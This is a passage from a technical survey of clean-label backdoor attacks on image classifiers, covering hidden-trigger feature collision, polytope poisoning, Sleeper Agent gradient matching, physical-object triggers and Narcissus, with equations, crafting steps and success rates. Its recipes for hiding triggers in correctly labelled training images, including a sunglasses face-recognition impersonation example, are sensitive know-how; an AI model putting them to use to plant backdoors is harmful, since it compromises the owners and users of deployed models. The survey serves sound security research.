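|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source image | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Clean target image | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Triggered source image | (−0.8, 1) | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Poison halfway to the triggered image | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.85 |

Without poisons, the second entry is zero for every training image, so it doesn't help tell the classes apart. Weights of (1, 0) classify all the clean images correctly. They also classify the triggered source image as "source", with a score of −0.8, so the trigger has no effect.

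Now suppose the attacker adds poisons that look like target images and are labeled "target" but have the representation (−0.8, 1). Weights of (1, 0) misclassify them. If the first weight stays at 1, the second has to rise above 0.8 to correct the error. Weights of (1, 1.5) do so without changing the scores of the clean images, whose second entry is zero. But a triggered source image has the same representation as the poisons, so its score rises to 0.7 and the classifier labels it "target". The last layer has learned to respond to the trigger even though no training image contains it.

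In practice, the limit on pixel changes may stop a poison before it reaches the triggered image. Suppose the poison moves only halfway there from the clean target image, ending at (0.1, 0.5). Weights of (1, 0) already classify it correctly, with a score of 0.1. With the first weight at 1, any second weight above −0.2 classifies the poison correctly, but the trigger works only if the second weight is above 0.8. Any second weight between −0.2 and 0.8 therefore fits all the training labels without creating a backdoor.

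Training doesn't stop as soon as a label is correct, since the loss also rewards confidence, so a halfway poison still has some effect. As in the earlier calculation for a single weight, a training step on a poison with representation $r_p$ changes the weights by $\eta(1-p)\,r_p$. The score of a triggered image with representation $r_s$ then changes by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\,(r_p \cdot r_s)$$

where the dot stands for multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If the two-class softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training starts from weights of (1, 0), the poison that reached the triggered image has a p of 0.31. Its representation multiplied by that of the triggered image gives 1.64, so the first step raises the triggered image's score by 1.13η. The halfway poison has a p of 0.52 and a product of 0.42, so it raises the score by only 0.20η, less than a fifth as much.

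With enough training on these few points, the halfway poisons would create the backdoor too. A poor collision is less effective in practice for two reasons. Real training ends after a set number of passes, and real clean images vary a little along the second axis, so a large second weight would misclassify some of them.

Saha and colleagues drew a similar picture for a real network by projecting its representations onto two dimensions. Before the attack, most triggered source images were on the source side of the boundary, and the poisons were close to them. Training on the poisons shifted the boundary so that some, but not all, of the triggered images were on the target side. The poisons were not clearly separated from the clean target images, and Saha and colleagues give this as the reason a representation-based filter missed most of the poisons.

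Recent work on other backdoors gives some support to the idea of a trigger axis. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) identified a single direction in a network's activations that corresponds to the trigger, and showed that changing the activations along it changed the backdoor's behaviour. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor as a region of the feature space that several different input patterns can reach. This fits the hidden-trigger attack well, because the poisons and the triggered images look very different but reach the same region.

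### Results with two classes

In the main experiments, Saha and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an older image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet. They randomly chose ten pairs of ImageNet classes, such as unicycle and partridge, with one class in each pair as the source and the other as the target. They split the images of each class into 200 for making poisons, 800 for training and 100 for testing, so the attack was tested on source images that had not been used to make the poisons. Each trigger was a random pattern of colour 30 pixels wide, covering less than 2% of an image 224 pixels wide.

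For each pair, they made 400 poisons and added the 100 that came closest to their partners to the 800 clean target images. They then trained a new last layer to separate the two classes and left the rest of the network frozen. They describe this as poisoning 12.5% of the target data, which is the ratio of 100 to 800. Guo and colleagues' definition counts the poisons as part of the class, so it gives an in-class poison rate of 11.1%, or 100 of 900.

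A classifier trained without poisons correctly classified 98.7% of the triggered source images, so the patch did little on its own. Training on the poisons reduced accuracy on these images to 43.7%. With only two classes, every misclassified source image is assigned to the target class, so the attack success rate was 56.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 99.3% to 98.2%. The trigger appeared at ten random positions on each test image, so the backdoor did not depend on a fixed location.

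On CIFAR-10, accuracy on triggered source images fell much further, from 99.3% to 18.2%. But the conditions were easier for the attacker, so the comparison doesn't show that CIFAR-10 itself is easier to attack. Saha and colleagues added 800 poisons to 1,500 target images, so poisons made up about 35% of the class. The trigger covered 6% of the image instead of 2% and always appeared in the same corner.

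In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) criticise the hidden-trigger attack for needing a fixed feature extractor that the attacker knows, and for working only on hand-picked pairs of classes. The first criticism is accurate for these experiments, since Saha and colleagues made the poisons with the same network that the victim used. The second doesn't fit the results for last-layer training. Average accuracy on triggered source images fell to 43.7% for the random pairs, 42.8% for ten hand-picked pairs and 41.9% for ten pairs of dog breeds. These figures are close even though two dog breeds resemble each other far more than a unicycle resembles a partridge.

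### Trigger size, pixel limit and number of poisons

Saha and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. Trigger size made the largest difference. ASR, converted here from the reported accuracy, was 37.0% for a trigger 15 pixels wide, 56.3% for 30 pixels and 88.2% for 60 pixels. A larger patch should move the representation further, but they note that it can also cover the main object. They don't report how an unpoisoned classifier handles the 60-pixel patch, so some of the 88.2% may come from the patch covering the object rather than from the backdoor.

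The limit on pixel changes had surprisingly little effect on the ASR, which was 54.0% with a limit of 8 levels, 56.3% with 16 and 57.8% with 32. An attacker could therefore make the changes less visible by halving the limit from 16 levels to 8, and lose only 2.3 percentage points. Doubling it from 16 to 32 added only 1.5 points, which suggests that something other than the pixel limit was restricting the attack at 16 levels.

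The number of poisons had a strong effect. The table also gives results for *BadNets* poisons made from images of the source class.

| Poisons added to 800 target images | ASR, hidden trigger | ASR, *BadNets* | Clean accuracy, hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 44.5% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 57.6% | 98.2% |
| 200 | 70.0% | 73.0% | 97.6% |
| 400 | 78.6% | 77.7% | 96.1% |

The two attacks were about equally successful. The largest gap was 5 percentage points, while results for individual pairs typically varied by about 15 points around the average. This is expected because if a poison's representation exactly matched that of a triggered source image, the last layer would learn the same thing from the correctly labelled poison as from a mislabelled *BadNets* image. The results suggest that the match was close enough to have nearly the same effect. Under linear probing, hiding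 the trigger and correcting the labels barely reduced the attack's success, whereas in training from scratch, removing the wrong labels made the plain trigger nearly useless.

A theoretical analysis helps to explain why both the number of poisons and the size of the trigger matter. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study two classes whose images form bell-shaped clouds, with a linear classifier on top of fixed features. The attacker takes a share π of the source images, moves them a distance α in the direction of the trigger and gives them the target label. Training tilts the classifier towards the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test image is itself displaced by α, so for small π the push towards the target class is proportional to

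$$\pi\alpha^2$$

According to this formula, an attacker with a hundredth of the poisons needs a trigger that moves the representation ten times as far. The poisons in this model are mislabelled, but a good collision gives a correctly labelled poison the same representation, so the reasoning should still apply approximately.

The model also has a maximum ASR below 100%, because some source images lie so far on their own side of the boundary that no trigger of this kind can move them across. When 93% of clean images are classified correctly, the formula gives a maximum of about 98%, so this limit can't explain an ASR of 56%. More likely causes are too few poisons, too weak a trigger or imperfect collisions.

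### Attacks on classifiers with many classes

A two-class problem favours the attacker, because a triggered source image that is misclassified can only be assigned to the target class. Saha and colleagues also combined their ten pairs into a 20-class classifier. They added 400 poisons to the roughly 1,100 images of the target class and again trained only the last layer. For attacks on images from a single source class, the ASR averaged 69.3%, with a spread of about 15 points between pairs.

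With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the same number of poisons had an ASR of only 36.0%, but adding more helped:

| Poisons | ASR, one source class among 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 400 | 36.0% |
| 600 | 49.2% |
| 800 | 59.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.4% |

These numbers are small shares of the whole dataset but large shares of the target class. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, put 600 poisons at 0.05% of the ImageNet training set. This implies an average of about 1,200 images per class, so 600 poisons would make up about a third of the target class once added. An attacker would need to supply a large part of the images the victim collects for that class.

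Subramanya and colleagues repeated the 1,000-class attack on six newer networks, with 600 poisons and the same ten pairs. The average ASR ranged from 34.8% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to 83.9% on CaiT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The type of network doesn't fully explain the range, since the ASR was only 38.4% on another transformer, PatchConv. They also tested *BadNets* poisons on a third transformer, ViT-Base, where hiding the trigger again reduced the ASR by a small amount, from 69.6% with *BadNets* to 61.4%.

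Individual pairs varied widely around these averages, with ASRs from 6% to 60% on ResNet-50. Souri and colleagues, who saw similar variation with their own attack, suggest that some classes contain very large objects that dominate the image even when the trigger is present. Object size can't be the whole explanation, because the same pair may be difficult on one network and fairly easy on another. When the attacker wanted slot machines misclassified as Australian terriers, the ASR was 6% on ResNet-50 but 56% on ViT-Base. How the feature extractor represents the trigger and the two classes also seems to matter. An attacker who can download the victim's extractor could test pairs in advance and choose one that works.

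Subramanya and colleagues also made heatmaps of the parts of each triggered image that most influenced the prediction. In the vision transformers, the heatmaps clearly highlighted the trigger, although the training data had never included it. This is direct evidence that the poisons had linked the target class to the patch itself. In the convolutional networks, the most influential region usually did not include the trigger, even when the attack succeeded, so the same conclusion is harder to draw.

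### Why one source class is easier than all of them

The attacks so far were limited to one source class. Saha and colleagues also tried to make the trigger work on images from any of the other 19 classes in their 20-class classifier, and the ASR fell from 69.3% to 30.7%. They compare this with 5% for random guessing, but the rate without a trigger is probably lower. The classifier was 88.5% accurate on clean images, and if its errors were spread evenly over the 19 wrong classes, each would receive about 0.6% of predictions. The trigger therefore had a real effect on many classes but failed on most images.

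Saha and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the variety among the triggered images. Triggered images of unicycles lie fairly close together in feature space, and a few hundred poisons can cover their region. Triggered images from 19 classes are spread much more widely, and 400 poisons divided evenly among those classes would give each about 21.

The arithmetic of the last layer adds to the problem. The layer has a separate set of weights for each class, and a triggered unicycle becomes a partridge only if the partridge score exceeds the unicycle score. Training on a poison with representation r raises the weights of the target class and lowers those of every other class k by

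$$\eta\, p_k\, r$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. A poison that resembles a triggered unicycle has a high unicycle probability, so it mainly lowers the unicycle weights. It barely changes the coffeepot weights, and a triggered coffeepot keeps most of its original score. The higher target score helps on every class to the extent that the trigger shifts all images in a similar direction, which may be why the ASR did not fall to zero. For a reliable backdoor on all classes, though, the attacker needs poisons that resemble triggered images from each of them.

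## Does a hidden trigger survive when the victim retrains more of the network?

In the hidden-trigger results above, the victim trained only the last layer. The attack weakens when the victim also trains some of the earlier layers, and it almost never works when the victim trains the whole network. Later hidden-trigger attacks work in those conditions because the attacker designs the poisons for the victim's training process instead of for one fixed feature space. Most of these later attacks work much better if the attacker knows the victim's architecture.

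### Why feature collision needs frozen layers

Suppose a poison z has exactly the same representation as a triggered source image $\tilde{s}$. Under linear probing this remains true, because the feature extractor never changes. If the victim trains the extractor too, its weights θ change by some amount Δθ, and for small changes the gap between the two representations becomes

$$f(z;\theta+\Delta\theta) - f(\tilde{s};\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx \left(J(z) - J(\tilde{s})\right)\Delta\theta$$

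where J(z) holds the derivatives of z's representation with respect to the weights. The gap stays closed only if the change in weights moves both images in the same way. That is unlikely, since one looks like a partridge and the other like a unicycle with a patch on it, and they activate the early layers differently.

Training also tends to widen the gap. When the feature extractor is frozen, training can correct the error on a poisoned image only by moving the decision boundary. If more layers are trainable, the network can instead learn features that put the image back among the other partridges. This lowers the loss on that image, so little error remains to make the network associate the trigger with the target class.

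Shafahi and colleagues altered a picture of a frog so that its features matched those of an airplane picture in a small AlexNet pre-trained on CIFAR-10, then continued training every layer. After training, the frog was back among the other frogs in feature space, but the airplane had not moved with it. The decision boundary barely rotated even with 50 poisoned images, whereas a single poisoned image rotated it 23 degrees when only the last layer was trainable. The attack worked up to 60% of the time when they also overlaid a faint copy of the airplane on about 50 poisoned images. A backdoor attacker who did the same would be putting a faint trigger back into the training images.

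Saha and colleagues tested a milder change on AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They made poisons that matched triggered images at the last convolutional layer, conv5. When they trained only the last layer of a two-class classifier, accuracy on triggered source images was 50.4%, an ASR of 49.6%. When they trained all three fully connected layers from scratch, accuracy on those images rose to 64.6% and the ASR fell to 35.4%. Accuracy on clean images was about 98% both times.

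The convolutional layers stayed frozen in both versions, so the collisions at conv5 were as close as before. The attack was probably weaker because three new layers are more flexible and can separate images that match only approximately. The test is therefore little evidence about a victim who trains the whole network. Souri and colleagues tested that case on CIFAR-10, training three types of network from scratch with 1% of the images poisoned. The hidden-trigger attack had an average ASR of 4.1%, while their own attack, Sleeper Agent, averaged 80.5% on the same pairs of classes.

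### Surrounding a point in feature space

An attacker who doesn't have the victim's exact extractor faces a similar problem, because two images that are close together in a surrogate's feature space may be far apart in the victim's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this for targeted poisoning by placing several poisons around the test image in feature space, rather than each one on top of it.

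With k poisons $p_1, \dots, p_k$ and m surrogate extractors $f_1, \dots, f_m$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{p,\,c}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\left\|f_i(x_{\text{test}})-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,f_i(p_j)\right\|_2^2}{\left\|f_i(x_{\text{test}})\right\|_2^2}$$

Each poison must stay within a limit on pixel changes. The coefficients $c_{ij}$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1 for each extractor, so the inner sum is a weighted average of the poisons' representations. It can be any point in the convex polytope, the shape with those representations at its corners. The objective reaches zero when the test image's representation lies inside this shape for every extractor. Dividing by the size of the test image's representation prevents an extractor with large activations from dominating the sum.

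Zhu and colleagues proved that if the test image is inside the polytope, every linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to the target class will also assign the test image to it. This guarantee doesn't hold outside the polytope, where some linear classifier can assign all the poisons to the target class without misclassifying the test image. Surrounding the test image is also easier than feature collision, which requires hundreds or thousands of entries in a representation to match. In one example, feature collision left the outline of a fish visible in pictures of hooks, while the polytope method left no obvious pattern.

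The tests used 18 surrogate networks, three from each of six architectures. Dropout, which disables random units in a network, stayed on during poison crafting, so every step used slightly different versions of the surrogates. The victim trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, five of them poisoned pictures of ships, and the attacker wanted a particular frog classified as a ship. When the victim trained only the last layer, the polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most architectures, including some that were not among the surrogates. The feature collision attack never reached a 50% success rate.

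When the victim trained all the layers, though, the success rate fell almost to zero. It was exactly zero on ResNet50, even though the attacker had used that architecture as a surrogate. Zhu and colleagues then required the poisons to surround the test image at several depths in the network as well as at the end. This raised the success rate above 60% on every architecture used as a surrogate, but the attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which was not a surrogate. The improvement fits what Shafahi and colleagues saw, since early layers have more trouble separating images they already represent similarly.

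### Imitating a training step

A backdoor has to work on any triggered image from the source class, so surrounding one image isn't enough. Souri and colleagues start from the attacker's actual goal, which consists of two nested problems:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{source}}\left[L(T(x), y_{\text{target}}, \theta(\delta))\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} L(x_i+\delta_i, y_i, \theta)$$

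The attacker adds small changes δ to training images, chosen so that a network trained on them in the ordinary way will give the target label to source images with the trigger, T(x). Solving this problem exactly would require the attacker to work out how each pixel affects an entire training run, which takes far too much computation. Abbasi and colleagues credit a 2020 method based on meta-learning, which simulates only a few training steps, with making clean-label poisons that work on networks trained from scratch.

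Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues developed for targeted poisoning, looks only at the direction of the next step. The attacker holds the surrogate's weights fixed and changes the poisons' pixels to minimise

$$A = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\|}$$

- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the average loss on triggered source images with the target label. These are the poisons that a *BadNets* attacker would use, and a step that lowers this loss installs the backdoor. The attacker computes it privately and never releases the images.
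- $L_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the actual poisons, with their correct labels. Its gradient determines how the poisons will change the victim's weights.
- The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite.

A small training step of size η on the poisons alone changes the loss on triggered images by about

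$$\Delta L_{\text{adv}} \approx -\eta\,(1-A)\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\|$$

Whenever A is below 1, then, learning from the poisons makes the network more likely to give triggered images the target label.

Feature collision has the same effect in the last layer, where images with the same representation and label produce the same training step. Gradient matching applies the idea to all the layers together and doesn't require the representations to match.

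### Sleeper Agent

The gradients depend on the weights, and the victim's weights change throughout training. Poisons that match perfectly on a finished surrogate may match badly on the network that the victim is actually training. Sleeper Agent deals with this by retraining the surrogate while the attacker makes the poisons:

1. Train a surrogate on clean data.
2. Choose the images in the target class that have the largest training gradients, and give each a small random perturbation.
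3. Adjust the perturbations to lower A, with the trigger at random positions on the source images.
4. At regular intervals, retrain the surrogate on data that includes the current poisons, then continue with the new weights.
5. Stop after 250 adjustments.

The choice of images in step 2 matters because A measures only the gradient's direction. According to the formula for $\Delta L_{\text{adv}}$, a poison with a tiny gradient hardly moves the weights, even if that gradient points in the right direction.

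In the main tests, Souri and colleagues poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 10% of the target class, with changes of up to 16 levels per pixel value. The trigger was a coloured patch covering about 6% of the image. The surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-18 networks, with different random starting weights. The results show how much each step contributes:

| Version of the attack | ASR |
|---|---|
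| Trigger always in the same corner | 19.3% |
| Trigger at random positions | 34.0% |
| Random positions and surrogate retraining | 59.4% |
| Random positions and image selection | 63.5% |
| All three | 85.3% |

Clean accuracy was 92.2%, almost the same as without poisons. Four rounds of retraining were enough, since eight raised the ASR by only about one point. Souri and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients during the victim's training and found that the full attack kept them much better aligned than the version without retraining or selection. This is good evidence that the attack works through gradient alignment, as intended.

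The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 85.3% but was above 95% in most trials, so the attack must have done badly on some pairs of classes.

Fewer poisons also worked, though less reliably:

| Poisons | In-class poison rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 24.7% |
| 100 | 2% | 49.8% |
| 250 | 5% | 72.5% |
| 400 | 8% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 10% | 85.3% |

The pixel limit affected Sleeper Agent far more than it affected the hidden-trigger attack under linear probing. Halving the limit from 16 levels to 8 lowered the ASR by about 2 percentage points for the hidden-trigger attack, but by 48 points, to 37.3%, for Sleeper Agent. At least on CIFAR-10, an attacker who wants a hidden trigger to survive training from scratch has to alter the poisons more visibly.

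Sleeper Agent doesn't strictly need images from the target class. When Souri and colleagues chose the images with the largest gradients from all ten classes and kept their correct labels, the attack success rate was 41.9% with 1% of the training set poisoned and 66.5% with 3%. Feature collision can't use images from other classes this way because it relies on poisons that carry the target label.

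On ImageNet, an attack with 500 poisons had an ASR of 44.0% on ResNet-18 and 41.0% on MobileNetV2. Those 500 poisons make up 0.05% of the dataset but roughly two-fifths of a typical class. With 250 poisons, the ASR on ResNet-18 was 27.3%. Retraining was important here too, since the ASR with 500 poisons was 22.0% without it.

### When the attacker doesn't know the architecture

Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 had an attack success rate (ASR) of only about 30% on MobileNetV2 and VGG11, even with surrogate retraining. Poisons made on a mixture of four surrogates worked better, even though none of the four had the victim's architecture. Without retraining, their ASR was 63.1% on ResNet-18, 55.3% on VGG11 and 42.4% on MobileNetV2. Another mixture reached 70.3% on ResNet-18, but half of its networks were ResNet-34s, a deeper version of the same design, so the victim's architecture was not really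 unknown to the attacker.

Retraining a varied set of surrogates might improve these figures but would take more computation. Attacks using four surrogates of the victim's own architecture had an ASR of 88.5% with retraining and 74.8% without.

### Real objects as triggers

A digital patch is of little use to someone walking past a camera, so *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) uses ordinary objects as hidden triggers. In its example, an employee puts on a particular pair of sunglasses and a face recognition system identifies the employee as the chief executive. The training data contains slightly altered photographs of the chief executive, correctly labelled and without the sunglasses.

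A real object varies in size, angle and lighting between photographs, so the network has to learn more than a fixed pattern of pixels. Dao and colleagues treat this as a problem of dataset distillation, condensing a large dataset into a small one that trains a similar network. Here, they condense photographs of the source class with the object, falsely labelled as the target class, into a small set of correctly labelled poisons.

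They tried three ways of making the two match. Parameter matching compares the weights themselves. Starting from weights $\theta_t$, it looks at where m training steps on the mislabelled photographs would lead, $\theta^*_{t+m}$, and tries to get there with one step on the poisons:

$$A_{\text{PM}} = \frac{\|\theta^*_{t+m}-\theta_{t+1}(\delta)\|_2^2}{\|\theta^*_{t+m}-\theta_t\|_2^2}$$

The value is 1 if the poisons leave the weights where they were and 0 if one step covers the whole distance.

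Gradient matching is an extended version of Sleeper Agent. Its adversarial loss is the gap between the source score and the target score, which favours confident misclassification, and the attacker takes the surrogate's weights from different stages of training. Feature matching makes the average representation of the poisons equal the average representation of the trigger photographs:

$$A_{\text{FM}} = \left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\tilde{s}_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(z_j)\right\|_2^2$$

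Here $\tilde{s}_i$ are the n trigger photographs and $z_j$ the k poisons. The hidden-trigger attack pairs individual images instead.

The attacker in these tests knew the victim's architecture and could alter 10% of the target class (26 to 30 images), and the victim started from a pre-trained network. On faces, gradient matching and feature matching had ASRs of at least 95% with sunglasses or a fake beard, whether the victim trained only the last layer (linear probing) or the whole network (full fine-tuning). Animal images were harder to attack because the trigger object could appear anywhere in the picture. When the trigger was a phone next to a cat, moving from linear probing to full fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 87.1% to 61.5% for gradient matching, from 87.7% to 32.2% for feature matching and from 84.7% to 2.2% for parameter matching.

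In a separate comparison under full fine-tuning, the hidden-trigger attack had a success rate (ASR) of about 1% or less with either a phone or a tennis ball as the trigger. Sleeper Agent reached 51.1% with the phone and 62.9% with the tennis ball, and the new gradient matching attack reached 65.5% and 74.2%.

Under full fine-tuning, gradient matching even had a higher ASR than about 30 openly mislabelled photographs of cats with phones, which reached 56.4%. Dao and colleagues conclude that their poisons teach the network more general features of the object. The poisons may also have done better because the attacker made them using half of all the trigger photographs, far more than the 30 or so in the mislabelled set. The test included the photographs the attacker had used, so the ASR on new ones may be lower.

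These poisons transferred poorly to other architectures. In tests with 20% of the target class poisoned, poisons crafted by gradient matching on one architecture had an ASR of at most 2.4% on any other. A mixture of all four architectures worked well on the three convolutional networks and reached 37.2% on a small vision transformer, but the mixture included every victim's architecture, so this test doesn't measure transfer to an unknown architecture.

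*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the project, shows how much the choice of people can matter. With a smaller pixel limit, gradient matching had an ASR of 98% for one pair of people and zero for another. For the first pair, a network trained without poisons already misidentified 26% of the sunglasses photographs, possibly because the target person wore similar glasses in some training images. The paper also reports that the wrong objects or people could activate the backdoor by accident, which might alert the system's owner.

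### Success rates by training regime

The datasets, triggers and poison rates differ too much to rank all these attacks together. The table therefore groups results by experiment, and only figures for the same attack and trigger are directly comparable.

| Source | Attack | What the attacker knows | What the victim trains | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Hidden trigger, matched at conv5 | The frozen layers | Last layer | 49.6% |
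| Saha and colleagues | Hidden trigger, matched at conv5 | The frozen layers | Last three layers | 35.4% |
| Dao and colleagues | Parameter matching, tennis ball | The architecture | Last layer | 93.8% |
| Dao and colleagues | Parameter matching, tennis ball | The architecture | All layers, pre-trained | 26.9% |
| Dao and colleagues | Feature matching, tennis ball | The architecture | Last layer | 93.7% |
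| Dao and colleagues | Feature matching, tennis ball | The architecture | All layers, pre-trained | 59.2% |
| Dao and colleagues | Gradient matching, tennis ball | The architecture | Last layer | 95.1% |
| Dao and colleagues | Gradient matching, tennis ball | The architecture | All layers, pre-trained | 75.3% |
| Souri and colleagues | Sleeper Agent on VGG11 | The architecture | All layers, from scratch | 75.2% |
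| Souri and colleagues | Sleeper Agent on VGG11 | Not the architecture (one ResNet-18 surrogate) | All layers, from scratch | 32.0% |

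## How have later attacks needed fewer and less visible poisons?

The label-consistent attack puts the trigger in every poison and needs about 300 poisons on CIFAR-10, or 6% of the target class. Later attacks of this kind need fewer poisons and alter each image less. By 2026, one had reached an ASR of 96% on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisons, without changing any pixel value by more than 10 levels.

Most of the improvement came from better triggers. Turner and colleagues used an arbitrary pattern and altered the rest of the image so that the network would have to learn the pattern. Later attackers mostly left the image content unchanged and looked for patterns that a network learns easily.

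### Faint stripes and reflections

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, spread a faint pattern over the whole image instead of adding a patch. For the handwritten digits of MNIST they used a ramp, which adds

$$v(i,j) = \frac{j\,\Delta}{m}$$

to the pixel in row i and column j, where m is the number of columns and Δ is the strength. The image gets slightly brighter from left to right. The digits have an almost uniform dark background, so a person barely notices the change but a network can detect it easily. Traffic signs have more texture, which would hide a ramp from the network too. For these, Barni and colleagues used a wave that produces f pairs of light and dark vertical stripes:

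$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

The attacker needs many images, but only from the target class, and doesn't have to know anything about the victim's network. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on MNIST for a ramp of strength 30 in the training images.

| Target digit | 20% of class poisoned | 30% | 40% | 40%, test strength raised to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 71% | 85% | 96% |
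| 4 | 23% | 67% | 69% | 88% |
| 7 | 28% | 49% | 70% | 86% |
| 9 | 67% | 73% | 91% | 99% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell rapidly when less than 20% of a class was poisoned, and even 20% is about 1,200 images. On traffic signs, with 20% of the class poisoned, the ASR ranged from 26% to 73% at the weakest test strength and from 78% to 93% at the strongest, depending on the target sign. These figures overstate the attack's overall success because Barni and colleagues averaged them over the seven of 15 classes that were easiest to attack.

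A visible pattern can also escape notice if it looks like an ordinary flaw in a photograph. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses reflections, like the faint second scene in a picture taken through a window. The researchers modelled how real reflections form and added simulated ones to the poisons. They report high success rates on five datasets.

Reflections performed much worse in a later test. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the reflections invisible and poisoned 20% of the target class in six datasets, three of which had only 100 images per class. The attack success rate never exceeded 11%. The small datasets and the fainter reflections may both have lowered it, so the result doesn't show how well clearly visible reflections work.

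### Narcissus: a trigger that resembles the target class

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier clean-label attacks need many poisons because their triggers are unrelated to the target class, so the network has to learn the connection from the poisons alone. Their attack, Narcissus, instead computes a trigger that already pushes a network towards predicting the target class.

The attacker needs some images from the target class and a rough idea of the victim's task, but no images from the victim's other classes. For a face recognition system, the attacker could use their own photographs and download pictures of unrelated people. The attack has five steps:

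1. Train a surrogate on public images of a similar kind. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and made sure that none of its classes overlapped with the victim's.
2. Train the surrogate for five more passes on images from the target class.
3. Start with a blank pattern and adjust it 1,000 times, so that adding it to target-class images makes the surrogate more confident in their correct label. Keep every value within the limit.
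4. Add the finished pattern to a few randomly chosen images from the target class and leave their labels unchanged.
5. At test time, add the pattern to any image at about three times its original strength.

The third step solves

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_{x \in D_t} L(x+\delta, y_{\text{target}}, \theta_s)$$

where $D_t$ is the attacker's set of target-class images and $\theta_s$ are the surrogate's weights. The label-consistent attack looks for the change that *maximises* the loss for the same label, separately for each image, and then adds an unrelated trigger. Narcissus looks for one change that *minimises* the loss on all the images together, and this change is the trigger. The label-consistent attack weakens the evidence in the content, whereas Narcissus leaves the content intact and makes the trigger itself strong evidence.

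Zeng and colleagues describe the pattern as pointing towards the inside of the target class. This direction depends mainly on the target class, so the attacker can find it without data from the other classes, and it should be similar across networks. An ordinary adversarial perturbation only has to push an image across the nearest decision boundary, whose position depends on the other classes and on the particular network.

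On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues poisoned 25 pictures of birds, which is 0.5% of the class and 0.05% of the training set, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels. The ASR was 97.4%, and clean accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 95.6% without poisons. With the same number of poisons, the dirty-label *BadNets* attack reached an ASR of 88.1%, even though its patch had no limit on pixel changes.

Narcissus also worked on larger images. On PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 celebrities, three poisoned photographs of the target person produced an ASR of 99.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, 50 poisons gave an ASR of 85.8%. These poisons made up 0.05% of that dataset too, but 10% of the target class.

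The attack did not need a surrogate that exactly matched the victim model. Zeng and colleagues tested all nine pairings of three architectures as surrogate and victim, and the ASR was between 82% and 100%. A surrogate that had never trained on the target class still gave 85.9%. Training the surrogate on the target class for fifteen passes instead of five lowered the ASR from 97.4% to 83.8%, possibly because an overtrained surrogate is already so confident that the search has little left to improve.

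### Why would an easier image teach the network a trigger?

The success of Narcissus is surprising because a network learns little from images it already classifies confidently, and it should learn even less from a poisoned image with extra evidence for its label.

A likely explanation is that the network doesn't have to learn the pattern from the poisons alone. If the pattern resembles features that real birds share, thousands of clean bird pictures also train the network to respond to it. The poisons then only have to strengthen that response, which they could do early in training, when the network's predictions are still uncertain for every image. Zeng and colleagues don't test this timing directly, but they find that networks retain the pattern about as firmly as the natural features of the class.

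A pattern that resembles the target class might fool even a network trained without poisons. The poisons would then be unnecessary, and the pattern would be an adversarial perturbation rather than a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues report an ASR of 0.4% on CIFAR-10 for such a network. If they measured this with the Narcissus pattern at its test strength, nearly all of the attack's success comes from the poisoning.

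### COMBAT: training the trigger against a poisoned network

The surrogate in Narcissus is trained only on clean images, but the victim's network will also have trained on poisons. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this mismatch by training the surrogate together with a generator, a second network that produces a different faint trigger pattern for each image.

Training alternates between two updates. In the first, the attacker adds the generator's current pattern to some of the target-class images and trains the surrogate on the result with correct labels, as the victim would. In the second, the attacker holds the surrogate fixed and updates the generator's weights φ to minimise

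$$\sum_{(x,y)} \left[ L(T_\phi(x), y_{\text{target}}, \theta_s) + \lambda_2 \|\delta_\phi(x)\|_2 + \lambda_d\, L(T_\phi(x), y, \theta_{\text{clean}}) \right]$$

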